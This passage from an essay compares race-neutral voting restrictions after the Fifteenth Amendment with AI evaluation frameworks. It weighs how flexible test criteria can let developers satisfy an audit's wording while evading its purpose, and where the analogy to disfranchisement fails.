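A government framework may leave the choice of tests open on purpose. According to a commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights, a draft evaluation framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that houses CAISI, has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. Each organization is supposed to adapt the framework to its own aims and system. This flexibility makes sense because a hiring tool and a chatbot have different risks, but it also lets an organization complete an assessment without examining its most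 serious risk.

AI rules differ from the voting laws in degree. Members of Congress disagreed in 1869 about how far the Fifteenth Amendment should reach, and in 2026 the justices in *Callais* still disagreed about what Congress could do to enforce it. But the amendment plainly forbade states to deny citizens the vote because they were Black. Some AI rules also have a clear core requirement. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks, and employment law forbids racial discrimination whether a person or a program chooses whom to hire.

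A contract or a developer's public promise can supply a purpose where no law does. If a company says that a test will show whether its model helps beginners make poisons, critics can fairly hold it to that claim. If it publishes a score without saying what the score is for, critics can call the test uninformative, but they would have trouble showing that the company had defeated the test's purpose. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks, about a third, included a statement of which risks they did not cover.

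### What citizens lost

Disfranchisement took political rights from people because of their race. It also took away the ordinary means of regaining those rights, because the people it excluded could no longer vote against the officials responsible. In Mississippi it kept them off juries as well. A developer that fails an audit may lose sales, but it does not lose political rights.

Comparing voting tests with AI audit criteria can trivialize the history. It can make disfranchisement sound like clever drafting and leave out the killings and fraud that had already kept many Black men from voting. It can also make a company with a careless test sound like a white supremacist government. And the loss of voting rights is still a current issue. The day after the Supreme Court decided *Callais*, the Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Undermines Black Political Participation in Devastating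 Ruling* (2026) described how states had hidden their intentions behind race-neutral language, and said the Court had "gutted" the main remaining protection.

A defender of the comparison can reply that it concerns how rules work and does not equate the wrongs. A neutral condition can let someone obey the wording of a ban while defeating its aim, whether the result is a stolen election or an unsafe product. Lawyers already apply ideas from voting cases to other fields, as the Supreme Court did when it cited *Gaston County* in *Griggs*, a case about job tests. Some AI audits also concern racial discrimination directly. If hiring software rejects qualified Black applicants, the wrong is the same kind as in *Griggs*, though still not the same as losing the vote.

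This reply is sound as long as anyone making the comparison also says who wrote the voting rules and whom those rules harmed. The moral case for the Voting Rights Act's strongest remedies does not carry over to AI, because it rested on the states' long resistance to the Constitution, and an AI company with a weak benchmark has done nothing comparable. A regulator that wants the company to prove its model safe needs a different justification, such as the harm the model could do and the company's better access to the evidence. Drug makers, for example, must show that a new medicine is safe before they can sell it, even if no one has accused them of wrongdoing.
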